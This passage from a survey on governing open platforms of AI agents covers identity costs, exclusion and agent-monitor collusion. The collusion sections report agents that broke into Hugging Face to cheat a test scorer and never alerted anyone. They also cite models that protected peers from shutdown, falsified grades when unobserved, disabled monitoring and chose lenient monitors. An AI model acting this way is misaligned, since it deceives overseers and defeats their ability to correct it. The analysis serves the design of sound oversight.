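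A firm could mislead the sanction-revising system in much the same way. If it exceeds the posting limit only in quiet hours, when users are content anyway, the system will collect evidence that breaking the limit does no harm. In systems that count complaints as conflicts, a firm gains more by using false complaints to obtain a norm than to remove one rival, because the norm binds all its competitors.

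The operator could defend itself by suspending a norm for randomly chosen agents and comparing their results with everyone else's. Agents could not choose their group, so they would find it harder to create a false pattern. The trial would also provide evidence about norms that everyone obeys, which neither system can learn about because there are no violations to learn from. But it would give some firms a temporary advantage over their competitors, who might reasonably object.

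### How often to change the rules

Agents need time to learn a new norm, and the operator needs time to find out whether it works. In the sanctions example, the success rate should rise from 84% to 88%. With 100 cases before the change and 100 after it, chance alone would typically shift the measured rate by about five percentage points, so an operator that revised its norms after every 100 cases would mostly be reacting to noise. With 1,000 cases in each period, the typical error falls to about 1.5 points.

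Morales and colleagues treat frequent changes to norms as a fault, because agents need a common framework for dealing with one another. In a sample run, BASE went through 251 sets of norms without settling, while IRON settled after 41. A slower procedure for changing norms also makes manipulation harder. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* would let ordinary rules, such as tariffs, change fairly easily but require a more demanding procedure to change the higher rules that govern such changes. The marketing platform could then add an exemption within hours of a product recall, while the right to appeal would remain hard to change.

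### Choosing the objective

All these systems need someone to decide what counts as success. IRON's designer specifies which states are undesirable, which in the junction experiment meant only collisions. Morales and colleagues would like to add traffic flow, but the two goals conflict because cars that stop to avoid a collision can cause a jam. Objectives may also change while the system runs and make existing norms ineffective, as Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues point out in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*.

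On a marketing platform, the choice of objective can determine whether a norm has positive or negative synergy. A ban on false claims may have negative synergy if the objective is total sales, because false claims increase sales, but positive synergy if the objective is that buyers are satisfied a month later. A maintenance agent could calculate both figures correctly and still have no way to decide which one to use.

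Leaving the choice to the agents doesn't make it neutral. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), in which language-model agents draft a constitution for AI agents, notes that a model's legal drafting reveals values it acquired in training. If most firms use the same model, a vote among their agents may largely repeat that model's preferences. The users who buy the kettles have no agent on the platform, so they would have no vote.

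## Excluding agents and keeping them out

Changing a norm does little to stop an agent that will break the new one too. Rehák and colleagues' other response was to cut such an agent off, but they did not say who should do it. Individual agents can refuse to deal with the offender, agents can share a list of offenders to avoid, or the operator can remove the offender from the system.

### Who does the excluding

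An agent can decide on its own to stop dealing with a cheat, and can do so immediately after a bad deal. The trust model that Rehák and colleagues implemented in 2005 worked this way. Refusal protects only the agent that refuses, so a cheat on a platform with 1,000 possible partners could swindle each of them once.

A shared blacklist lets one victim's experience protect every agent that reads it. Each agent still decides whether to follow the list, and someone must decide whose entries to believe. Alechina and colleagues describe a design by Grizard and colleagues in which separate controller agents lower an offender's reputation. Ordinary agents avoid partners with low reputations, which eventually shuts the offender out. However, a false entry can make an honest agent lose most of its partners.

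When the platform operator removes an agent by closing its account or rejecting its signature, the removal takes effect for everyone at once, protecting even users who have never heard of the offender. Mistakes are also most expensive here, because the firm behind a wrongly removed agent loses all its business on the platform.

None of these measures lasts if the offender can return under a new name.

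### Why newcomers have to pay

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) studied what happens when players can freely take new names. In their model, random pairs of players meet in each round. Both earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the full record of every name. After each round, a share $\alpha$ of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives.

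If players can't change their names, a mild punishment is enough to deter misbehaviour. Players defect against anyone who misbehaved in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. This stops working if players can change names easily, because a player can defect, take a new name and be treated as a newcomer.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes defect against them. If 10% of players leave each round, established players need to defect against newcomers about 58% of the time. An established player then earns 1.06 a round on average, while a newcomer loses 0.05 in its first round. Cheating gains a player 1 immediately, but if it returns as a newcomer, it earns 1.11 less in the next round. It has a 90% chance of still being there, so its expected loss is also 1, which cancels the gain.

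Honest newcomers bear the same cost. They recover about half of it later by exploiting other newcomers, and the rest is lost. As a share of what full cooperation would earn, the loss is

$$\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha},$$

or about 5% when 10% of players leave each round and 11% when 20% do.

When players can create new identities for free, an established name must be worth enough more than a new one to deter cheating. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to make newcomers give up some of their payoff to established players. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable pattern of behaviour does significantly better than this in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Distrusting newcomers only after someone has misbehaved would make little difference, because with 1,000 players and a 1% error rate, someone almost always has. Free identities therefore lead to distrust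 of newcomers, even if nearly all of them are honest.

The token mechanism puts newcomers at a similar disadvantage by giving them no tokens, so they cannot post at first. If newcomers received some, an agent could spend them, do no checking, and rejoin for more. If 2% of posts are bad, earning a first token by checking takes 50 checks on average, or 5 units of effort at 0.1 per check. A newcomer will usually receive a free token sooner, because each agent that posts gives one to a randomly chosen agent. If most agents have enough tokens to post, a newcomer waits about as long as an average agent takes to make one post.

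An agent that returns under a new name faces the same short wait and loses any tokens it left behind. The wait and the lost tokens are enough for this mechanism, which discards bad posts but excludes no agents. They would not keep out an agent that had been excluded for a profitable fraud.

Re-entry causes more trouble in the version where committees judge posts, because members can fall into debt. Alechina and colleagues expect few members to leave to escape debt, since honest members gain tokens on average. But always voting "unacceptable" roughly breaks even on average, so an agent that votes this way, abandons its name when it is behind and keeps it when it is ahead would profit without reading any posts.

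### What a new identity must cost

Suppose an honest agent earns 1 unit a round and a cheat earns 3. If the platform detects and excludes the cheat with probability 0.1 in each round, the cheat lasts ten rounds on average and gains

$$\frac{2}{0.1}=20$$

more than it would by being honest. A new identity must therefore cost more than 20, or the cheat will do better by buying another after each exclusion. An agent with nothing honest to sell would otherwise earn nothing, so it gives up only if an identity costs more than 30.

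An honest agent needs 20 rounds to earn back a fee of 20, so one that expects to stay for fewer rounds will not join. Better detection reduces this problem, since doubling the detection rate halves the necessary fee.

Wrongful exclusions have the opposite effect. Let $p$ be the chance of excluding a cheat in each round, $f$ the chance of excluding an honest agent, and $g$ the gain from cheating. If excluded agents buy new identities, the fee $F$ must satisfy

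$$F > \frac{g}{p-f}.$$

With $f = 0.01$, the fee must be above 22, and honest agents lose about 0.22 a round replacing their identities. With $f = 0.05$, the fee must be above 40, and honest agents lose 2 a round, twice what they earn, so an entry fee does not work when a platform excludes honest agents this often.

Fees also affect rich and poor agents differently. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which a unit of money is worth one-hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones. In their game, a fee would have to be about 111 to stop a wealthy player from cheating, but a poor player expects to earn only about 10 in total. Sharing the fees among members would return most of the money, but not to those that leave early, and some agents might stay only to collect their share.

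Another option is a *bond*, a deposit that an agent forfeits if the operator excludes it. If the operator returns the bond to honest agents when they leave, they lose only the use of the money in the meantime. A bond works better than a fee against an agent that plans to cheat and leave for good, because the agent can still lose the bond after joining, whereas the fee is gone whatever it does. Friedman and Resnick object that a central authority must decide who forfeits, but this matters less on a platform that already has an operator.

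They prefer an identity that is free but irreplaceable. A trusted intermediary checks each person's real identity and certifies one pseudonym per person for a given community. The certificate uses a *blind signature*, a cryptographic method that lets the intermediary sign a pseudonym without seeing it. Nobody can then link the pseudonym to the person, but an excluded person cannot get another one. Players need not distrust newcomers who use these pseudonyms. Someone could still cheat by borrowing other people's real identities.

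### Warnings, probation and appeal

Permanent exclusion for a first offence is severe when honest agents make mistakes. If they err in 1% of rounds and stay for ten rounds on average, about 9% will be excluded before they would have left on their own. Friedman and Resnick argue that accidents must carry some penalty, because cheats would otherwise claim that their offences were accidents. But in their model, one round of punishment is enough when names are permanent. At a 1% error rate, players still get at least 98% of the payoff from full cooperation.

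Ye and Steinhardt's simulations provide some evidence for graduated sanctions, which start mild and become heavier with repeated offences. With the fine-tuned chatbot agents, escalating penalties for rejected reports worked much better than immediate removal. But those sanctions applied to false reports, so the result may not carry over to agents that deceive customers.

A warning suits an accidental violation because the agent gains nothing from repeating it. A firm that copied the wrong boiling time from its supplier can correct the figure once warned. An agent that plans to leave already knows it is breaking the norm, and the warning gives it more time to profit.

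Suppose monitors flag a cheat in 10% of rounds and an honest agent in 1%, and their errors are independent. The table compares three rules for a cheat that ignores warnings.

| Rule | Average time before an honest agent is out | Average gain from cheating before exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The first flag excludes | 100 rounds | 20 |
| The second flag excludes | 200 rounds | 40 |
| A second flag within 10 rounds excludes | About 1,150 rounds | About 51 |

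Letting warnings expire protects honest agents very well, but the platform would need a bond of more than 51 instead of 20. A cheating agent that knows the rule could also behave honestly for ten rounds after each warning. It would then cheat about half the time and rarely be excluded.

Probation limits what newcomers can do until they have built up a record. If an honest newcomer would normally earn 1 unit per round but can do only a tenth of its normal business for ten rounds, it loses 9 units of income. A returning cheat that waits out its probation loses the same amount, so ten rounds are too few to deter cheating that gains 20 units. Friedman and Resnick consider such slow starts less efficient than dues, because the lost business benefits nobody.

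An appeal can correct a mistaken exclusion, while a warning only delays it. The detector in the earlier example flagged 67 agents, 49 of them innocent. Suppose all 67 appeal, and a reviewer clears 90% of the innocent agents and 10% of the adversarial ones. About five innocent and 16 adversarial agents then stay excluded, so the share of exclusions that are correct rises from 27% to 77%. The reviewer needs new evidence to do this well, such as a laboratory report on the kettle. If it only rereads the post with the same language model, it will probably repeat the mistake. Ye and Steinhardt did not test appeals.

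### Identities for AI agents

A platform can exclude a name, a running copy of an agent or the agent's owner. A name is easy to replace, and some other labels cover too many agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that two agents from the same software release may share a version tag, so banning that version would also exclude honest firms whose agents run it.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each *instance* of an AI system, roughly one chat session with one user. The ID could list past incidents and any instances that created the instance it identifies. If an agent started 100 others to run a deceptive campaign, an investigator could trace them all back to it. The ID scheme would have to stop attackers from forging IDs or attaching a genuine ID to a different instance. The paper recommends only limited experiments, in which services might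 restrict instances without IDs but would still admit them.

A later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), proposes adding *identity binding*, which links an agent to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its keeper. An intermediary could keep the owner's name private and disclose it when someone has a legal claim. An excluded owner could not return simply by renaming its agent, and a victim would have someone to pursue for damages. However, the loss of anonymity could endanger whistleblowers, and a leak could expose every owner.

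In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to say whether such systems would work at scale. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, found mature methods for identifying running software but no standard covering an agent's whole lifecycle. For example, Google's A2A protocol lets an agent publish a signed card describing its operator and skills, but nobody else has to confirm the description. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, would bind agents to their owners, but its security section was still unwritten.

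Otsuka and colleagues also cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys. A platform that blocks such a key to stop one agent also blocks every other agent using it.

One large registry already runs on ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains between late January and 13 May 2026. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% of the agents had both a valid registration file and a declared service.

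Anyone can register an identity, and owners can transfer theirs, so an agent with a bad record could get a new identity or buy one with a good record. The rules forbid owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of faking or destroying a reputation at 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

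The ratings would also make a poor blacklist. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings, averaging 99.9. The standard sets almost no limit on a rating's size, so a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Under the standard, users should choose which reviewers to count instead of averaging every rating. This is currently difficult because 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, showed signs of being coordinated fake identities.

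### One owner, many copies

Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone can copy an agent's model and credentials and run many instances at once. Binding all the copies to one owner lets the platform exclude them together, although they can still cheat together before the platform reacts.

Suppose an owner runs 100 copies of an agent, each gaining 2 a round by cheating, and monitors detect each copy with probability 0.1 per round. If the platform excludes only the copies it detects, the owner gains 2,000 on average. If the first detection excludes all the copies, they will almost certainly last one round and gain 200. A bond just above 2 per copy would then be enough to make cheating unprofitable, instead of one above 20.

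This rule is much too harsh on honest owners, though. If monitors wrongly flag each honest copy in 1% of rounds, an owner with 100 copies has a 63% chance of exclusion in the first round. A better rule would exclude an owner only when monitors flag at least five copies in the same round. It would exclude the cheating owner in 98% of rounds and the honest one in 0.3%. These figures assume that the monitors' errors are independent, which is doubtful when all the copies make the same claim.

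Instance IDs help when only one copy is at fault, for example because an attacker has hijacked it. The platform can then exclude that copy and leave the owner's other agents running.

The platform must also identify which agents share an owner. Many addresses in the ERC-8004 registry hold several agents, but this does not prove common control. One account, associated with the Nookplot platform, registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Conversely, one owner can use many addresses to pose as many parties, which is called a *Sybil attack*. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that methods for proving that someone is a unique person do not carry over to agents, which are almost free to duplicate.

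*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore suggests issuing at most one root credential to each human principal and tracing every agent back to a root credential. The platform could then disregard multiple endorsements from the same person. But a firm could still use the credentials of several employees, much as Friedman and Resnick's cheat could borrow other people's identities.

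*AgentValve* (2026) instead limits how much a group of fake identities can gain. Each agent decides how much value it will risk on the agents it trusts, and these limits cap the total that can be lost. If honest agents have extended 100 units of trust to a group, its owner cannot increase that amount by adding 1,000 more identities. The owner could still cheat them out of the 100 units, but the platform would not have to work out how many identities were real.

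## Collusion between agents and their monitors

An owner with several identities can use one of them to check the others' posts and approve everything. Firms with different owners can get a similar result by agreeing to overlook each other's violations. A dedicated monitor can take a bribe or come to depend on the agents it watches. Misconduct can also go undetected without any agreement, because a monitor that runs on the same language model as the offender may make the same mistakes. An operator has to deal with collusion and shared mistakes separately, because breaking up alliances doesn't correct honest mistakes and an accurate monitor can still take a bribe.

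### Peers that cover for one another

Alechina and colleagues call a pattern of behaviour *m-resilient* if no group of up to $m$ agents can gain by departing from it together. Their mechanism, which pays agents tokens for finding violations, has this property in several respects. Every agent keeps a record of everyone's tokens, and the system stops if two records disagree, so a group cannot profit by inventing tokens. However, a single agent that only wants to cause damage can stop the system by lying about the record. A group also gains nothing on average if one member posts something bad for another to find and be rewarded. The system picks both the monitor and the agent that pays the reward at random, so the group is as likely to pay as to collect.

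The exception arises when agents break norms on purpose. Members of a coalition can volunteer to monitor and then approve each other's posts without checking them. Alechina and colleagues do not calculate what this is worth, but it follows from their model. Let $c$ be the share of posts that the system checks, $s$ the coalition's share of the volunteers, and $\kappa$ the value of a bad post that gets through, where an honest post is worth 1. A member's bad post gets through if nobody checks it or if the monitor is an accomplice, so on average it is worth

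$$\kappa\,\big[(1-c) + c\,s\big].$$

With $\kappa = 4$, the system normally checks 75% of posts, which makes a bad post worth exactly 1. If a coalition supplies 5% of the volunteers, its bad posts are worth 1.15. To bring this back to 1, the system must check

$$c = \frac{1-1/\kappa}{1-s} = \frac{0.75}{0.95} \approx 79\%$$

of posts. Once the coalition's share exceeds $1/\kappa$, or 25% here, even checking every post is not enough.

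Alechina and colleagues also propose raising the checking rate, but only while the coalition's share of all agents is below the tolerated rate of bad submissions, which was 2% in the earlier example. They do not explain this limit, which is much stricter than 25%. For larger coalitions, they propose that several agents check each post and that it be published only if none finds a violation. A bad post then gets past a check only if every agent checking it is an accomplice. The table applies the same calculation to groups of monitors.

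| Coalition's share of volunteers | Value of a bad post at 75% checking, one monitor | Checking needed, one monitor | Two monitors | Three monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.15 | 79% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 1.30 | 83% | 76% | 75% |
| 25% | 1.75 | 100% | 80% | 76% |
| 40% | 2.20 | Impossible | 89% | 80% |
| 60% | 2.80 | Impossible | Impossible | 96% |

Alechina and colleagues expect groups of three monitors to be enough in practice. Even under their 2% limit, three monitors can cope with a coalition of about 27% of agents, though each check then takes three times as much effort.

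These figures are for a coalition that places no value on tokens. An accomplice that reported the bad post would earn 50 tokens, which could save it 50 checks, or 5 units of effort at 0.1 per check. A patient coalition would prefer that saving to a lie worth 4 units. A coalition gains by covering for a member when the lie is worth more than 5 units, or when the accomplice already has more tokens than it can soon use.

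A coalition can also make up a larger share of the volunteers than of all agents. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents collude and all 50 volunteer. Of the other 950, half volunteer and half do not because they already have enough tokens. The coalition then makes up 5% of the agents but 9.5% of the volunteers. Since the token records are public, the platform could prevent this by refusing volunteers that already have enough tokens.

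When a violation is a matter of judgement, a coalition can also block honest posts. Alechina and colleagues calculate that if ten of 500 volunteers collude, the chance that two or more sit on a ten-member committee is below 1.5%. If two do, and the other eight members each misjudge a post 10% of the time, the chance of rejecting a good post rises from 0.16% to 3.8%. If 100 of the 500 volunteers collude, about 63% of committees would include at least two of them.

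### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the messages and the agents' written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents communicated, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

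Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that proposed it dropped the plan. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none did. Some thought reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it, and some took their concerns to the other agents instead.

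Some agents also ran experiments because the results would be useful to the others, even though doing so was likely to make them fail their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free riding, where agents leave such work to others. Free riding makes it hard to get self-interested agents to enforce norms, but it did not hinder this collusion.

The incident is weak evidence about how often agents in an open system would collude. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. They had similar tasks and were trying to cheat the same scorer, so they had little reason to compete. One OpenAI researcher said that the agents' training had included some cooperation with other agents. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 is not a rate for OpenAI's own agents either, because the company launched tens of thousands and the investigators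 studied those that used the message board. The 1,200 were also nearly identical and read the same messages, so they were not independent cases.

It does show that agents can collude without a person telling them to, and that an agent can recognise misconduct and still not report it. On a marketing platform, rival firms would gain from reporting each other, which makes such broad cooperation less likely. Cooperation becomes more likely if many firms use the same model and their agents share an interest in defeating the monitor.

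### Experiments on shielding and reporting

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested whether a language model would protect another model from being shut down. The researchers gave each of eight models a task and information about its past dealings with the other model, but no instruction to protect it. All eight showed protective behaviour, such as deliberately adding errors to their answers or disabling the shutdown process. They protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative, though the behaviour was stronger towards cooperative peers, with rates of up to 99%.

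Some of the models had to evaluate a peer, much as a monitor would. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes evaluators that pretended to grade accurately when they thought people were watching, but falsified the scores when they thought nobody was. An operator that tests its monitors openly could therefore wrongly conclude that they are honest.

The 99% figure is a maximum, so it does not show how often a typical monitor would shield a typical agent. The models also had nothing to gain from the peer's shutdown. Such an incentive might not be enough to make them report the peer, since Ye and Steinhardt's competing chatbot agents rarely reported one another until prompted. An experiment that gave agents both a cooperative history and a reward for reporting would show which had more influence.

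Telling agents that they will be monitored does not seem to reduce collusion much. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), researchers told agents making market decisions that their behaviour, their reasoning or both would be monitored. Collusion generally became only slightly less severe, and it increased significantly among agents that were implicitly prompted to collude and told that their reasoning would be monitored. When a language model rated the likelihood of collusion from the agents' written reasoning, its ratings barely changed, so a monitor that relied on the reasoning would have missed the increase.

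### Bribed and captured monitors

A dedicated monitor is easier to bribe than a randomly chosen peer because the briber knows in advance whom to pay. Suppose a firm wants to publish 20 false advertisements a month, each worth 3 units more than an honest one. It could offer a dedicated monitor up to 60 units a month to approve them all. If the platform instead picked a monitor at random from 500 volunteers for each post, bribing 25 of them would give each post only a 5% chance of going to a bribed monitor.

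A firm that can choose its own monitor may not need to bribe it, because monitors that depend on firms for work have a reason to be lenient if strictness would lose them customers. Language models may also choose lenient monitors. In experiments reported in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models tended to choose the least strict monitor available, and those less willing to be monitored disabled monitoring more often.

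It is hard to tell from a single mistake whether a monitor was bribed or negligent. If an honest monitor misses 10% of bad posts and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses five in a row from the same firm is one in 100,000. A record of which monitor approved each post would therefore expose a persistent accomplice once the violations were discovered, although a monitor that honestly misunderstands one firm's style of advertising would leave the same pattern.

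### Monitors with the same blind spots

In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a language-model trading agent received differently framed requests to take part in misconduct. In the 55 cases where the agent went along, it never named the misconduct. A copy of the model monitoring the same conversation might also miss the problem. This has not been tested on larger models, which are generally better at assessing themselves.

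Wijk and colleagues met a similar problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. One agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second GPT-5.6 Sol reviewer suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission. Wijk and colleagues found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they could not rule it out because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

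A monitor can read an agent's internal activations instead of relying on another model's judgement, but the activations may not reveal whether the agent is colluding. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) rebuilt a collusion detector and tested it on agents that had all been given the same instruction to collude. The detector flagged 88% of the agents that obeyed and 85% of those that refused. If half the agents obeyed, only 51% of those flagged would be colluders. The detector apparently responded more to the instruction than to the agent's decision.

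### Random assignment, mixed models and outside audits

Random assignment stops an agent from arranging who will check it, but it does not help if most possible monitors would shield the agent. Suppose 60% of a platform's agents run on the same model and copies of that model protect one another. By the earlier calculation, one or two random monitors per post would be too few even if every post were checked, and three would have to check 96% of posts. The platform could also hide the author's name, since models protected peers more strongly when they had cooperated with them before. An accomplice might still recognise the author, because language models can hide signals in ordinary-looking text.

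The platform can improve on random assignment by requiring at least one monitor to run on a different model from the author, though the operator then needs to know which model each agent really uses. Different models are less likely to make the same mistakes, which makes a second check more useful. Mixing models is less effective against shielding, because the eight models that protected their peers came from six developers.

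An outside auditor can check the monitors. If the auditor rechecks a random 2% of approved posts, it has a 33% chance of examining at least one of the 20 lies in the bribery example. Bribery would stop being profitable if discovery cost the firm and the monitor a combined total of more than about 180 units. The audit should look like ordinary work, since a monitor that can detect a test can behave honestly only while it is being tested.

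The auditor must also be independent of the organisation it examines. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, which gave them more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and extra data when they asked for it. But OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could redact non-public information from their report. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. They had six days on site, but METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

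Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced their judgement when drafting and editing the report. They stand by their conclusions, but an auditor that must be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. An open platform could reduce this pressure by letting someone other than the operator appoint the auditor, and by having every member accept, on joining, rules that guarantee the auditor's access and right to publish.

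## Peer and dedicated monitoring compared directly

Neither design is inherently safe, because peers can shield one another and a dedicated monitor can take a bribe. Choosing between them is hard because the two have mostly been tested on different tasks. A mathematical model, a simulation of mobile phones and two experiments with students allow a more direct comparison, since each covers both designs in the same setting.

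### A model in which enforcers need incentives too

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, compared two ways of keeping a group cooperative. Under *community enforcement*, members respond to misconduct by withdrawing their own cooperation. Under *specialised enforcement*, designated enforcers punish the offender. In the simplest version of the model, $k$ producers and one enforcer play the same game repeatedly. Each round has two steps:

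1. Each producer chooses a level of cooperation $x$. This costs the producer $x$ and gives every other member, including the enforcer, a benefit $f(x)$. More cooperation brings more benefit, but each extra unit adds less.
2. The enforcer chooses a punishment $y$ for each producer. This costs the enforcer $y$ and costs the producer $g(y)$.

Everyone sees everything that happens. A payoff in the next round is worth $\delta$ times as much as the same payoff now, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. A low $\delta$ can represent agents that are impatient or likely to leave soon. On the marketing platform, $x$ could be the effort a firm's agent puts into checking its claims, and $f(x)$ could be what each other member gains when users trust advertisements.

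In a single round, a producer does best by contributing nothing and an enforcer does best by punishing nobody. Appointing an enforcer therefore moves the problem of second-order free riding from the peers to the enforcer rather than solving it.

Suppose first that all $k+1$ members are producers. The strongest threat available to them is to stop cooperating forever once anyone contributes too little. It can sustain a level of cooperation $\hat{x}$ at which the saving from contributing nothing equals the value of what the offender would lose:

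$$\hat{x} = \delta k f(\hat{x}).$$

With an enforcer, the group can use a different threat. The enforcer punishes an offender once, and everyone then carries on as before. If the enforcer fails to punish, all producers stop cooperating. The highest levels of cooperation and punishment that this can sustain are

$$x^* = g(y^*) \quad\text{and}\quad y^* = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,k f(x^*).$$

For example, suppose a group has ten members, with $f(x)=\sqrt{x}$ and $\delta = 0.25$, and each unit the enforcer spends on punishment takes one unit from the offender. Ten producers without an enforcer can sustain a cooperation level of about 5.1. If one of them becomes the enforcer, the other nine can sustain a level of 9. A producer that contributes nothing saves 9 and loses 9 to the punishment. The enforcer spends 9 on punishing, but if it failed to punish, it would lose benefits of $9 \times 3 = 27$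 in every later round, which are worth 9 now when discounted by $\delta$.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that, when punishment is effective, the best arrangement leaves ordinary offenders entirely to the enforcer, while the community disciplines the enforcer. If other producers also stopped cooperating after every offence, they would weaken the enforcer's punishment, because the enforcer depends on the same cooperation. It would have less to gain from punishing and would give up less to do so. The offender would gain more from the weaker punishment than it lost from the withdrawn cooperation.

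Punishing the same offence repeatedly doesn't help either. An offender that expects more punishment in later rounds has less reason to resume cooperating, and the enforcer then receives less too.

### When the enforcer is weak

The best method depends on how much harm one more unit of the enforcer's effort does to the offender. If it always does at least one unit of harm, the enforcer should punish alone. If it always does less, the enforcer should still punish, but the other producers should also reduce their cooperation for a round while the offender keeps contributing, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call repentance. If the first units of punishment are effective and later ones are not, a partial reduction in cooperation is best.

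The table applies these results to the ten-member example. Without an enforcer, the cooperation level is 5.1 and the members' total payoff is 152 a round.

| Harm per unit the enforcer spends | Cooperation if only the enforcer punishes | Cooperation if producers also withdraw for a round | Total payoff under the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 146 |
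| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 162 |
| 1.25 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 177 |

When each unit does half a unit of harm, the nine producers cooperate more than ten would without an enforcer, but the group is worse off because it has one fewer producer. In this example, an enforcer is worth having only if each unit does more than about 0.66 units of harm. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that patient agents, large groups and effective punishment favour appointing an enforcer.

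In the published version of *Sustaining Cooperation*, the best arrangement uses any available enforcer at least a little, even a weak one. Pure community enforcement is nearly as good only when the enforcer is almost useless. An earlier version (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2015) drew the starker conclusion that less technologically advanced societies should rely on community enforcement. But the published result takes the enforcer as given. A group that can put its enforcer back to work as a producer may do better without one, as the table shows.

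"Effective" here covers the whole process of investigating, catching and punishing offenders. A monitor that can impose a large fine is still weak if it must spend a lot to find out whom to fine. An enforcer that can watch many interactions at once gets more from the same effort, which is a good argument for dedicated software monitors. Each enforcer can also be weaker if there are several at each interaction. Three are enough if each does at least a third of a unit of harm to the offender for every unit it spends.

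The basic model has no way to exclude only the offender, because cooperation benefits everyone present. In an extension, producers can withhold their benefits from a particular member, and this *ostracism* replaces repentance as the community's part of the punishment. The extension is a better fit for an open system that can block accounts.

### Turnover, mistakes and hidden information

The equations suggest that high turnover matters much less with an enforcer than without one, provided the enforcer itself stays. The condition for producers, $x^* = g(y^*)$, does not contain $\delta$ because punishment comes in the same round as the offence, so only the enforcer has to value future rewards.

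Acemoglu and Wolitzky give all players the same $\delta$, but the calculation can be repeated with different values. If the producers' $\delta$ falls from 0.25 to 0.1 and the enforcer's stays at 0.25, the enforcer can still sustain a cooperation level of 9. Ten producers without an enforcer could sustain only 0.8. A permanent monitor can therefore discipline agents that do not expect to stay long, provided it can reach them before they leave and are replaced.

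An enforcer also makes accidental slips less likely to end cooperation. Suppose each producer slips in 1% of rounds. If every slip makes everyone stop cooperating, cooperation among ten producers will last about ten rounds on average. With nine producers and an enforcer that fails to punish 1% of slips, it will last about 1,100 rounds, because it collapses only when a producer slips and the enforcer then fails to punish the slip. Both calculations assume that everyone can see what really happened. Acemoglu and Wolitzky leave for future work the case in which honest conduct looks like an offence, although this is the usual difficulty with a disputed advertisement.

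Even when members see little beyond their own interactions, one-time punishment by enforcers sustains more cooperation than a spreading boycott if punishment is effective enough or the members are patient enough. The result is stronger when enforcers know everything the producers know. When producers know more than enforcers, a more complicated scheme can use the difference to increase cooperation, but only from 493.827 to 493.830 in the published example.

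The threat that keeps the enforcer doing its job is harder to believe. If honest firms ended all cooperation after one missed punishment, they would hurt themselves, so they would have good reason to agree to carry on. The token mechanism's threat to close the system has the same weakness. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's more realistic variant, enforcers form a hierarchy in which higher ones punish lower ones, and cooperation collapses only if every level fails. All versions need the enforcer's failures to be visible, so they apply poorly to a monitor that takes bribes in secret.

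The model also identifies the best arrangement a group could sustain, but it doesn't predict what the group's members will do. They may take a long time to find that arrangement or never settle on it.

### Police and reputation in a simulated phone network

*An Agent-based Simulation Approach to Comparative Analysis of Enforcement Mechanisms* (Balke, De Vos and Padget, 2013) simulates mobile phones that share downloads. Each phone needs a complete file. It can download the whole file itself, or agree with nearby phones that each will download some pieces and send them to the others over a short-range connection, which uses less battery. A phone that takes the others' pieces without sending its own uses even less battery.

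Honest agents in the simulation always shared, and malicious agents never did. A third group, the utility agents, compared the energy they would save by cheating with the likely cost of being caught. Balke and colleagues tested three ways to keep these agents in line:

- *Private experience.* An agent refuses to work with any phone that has cheated it before.
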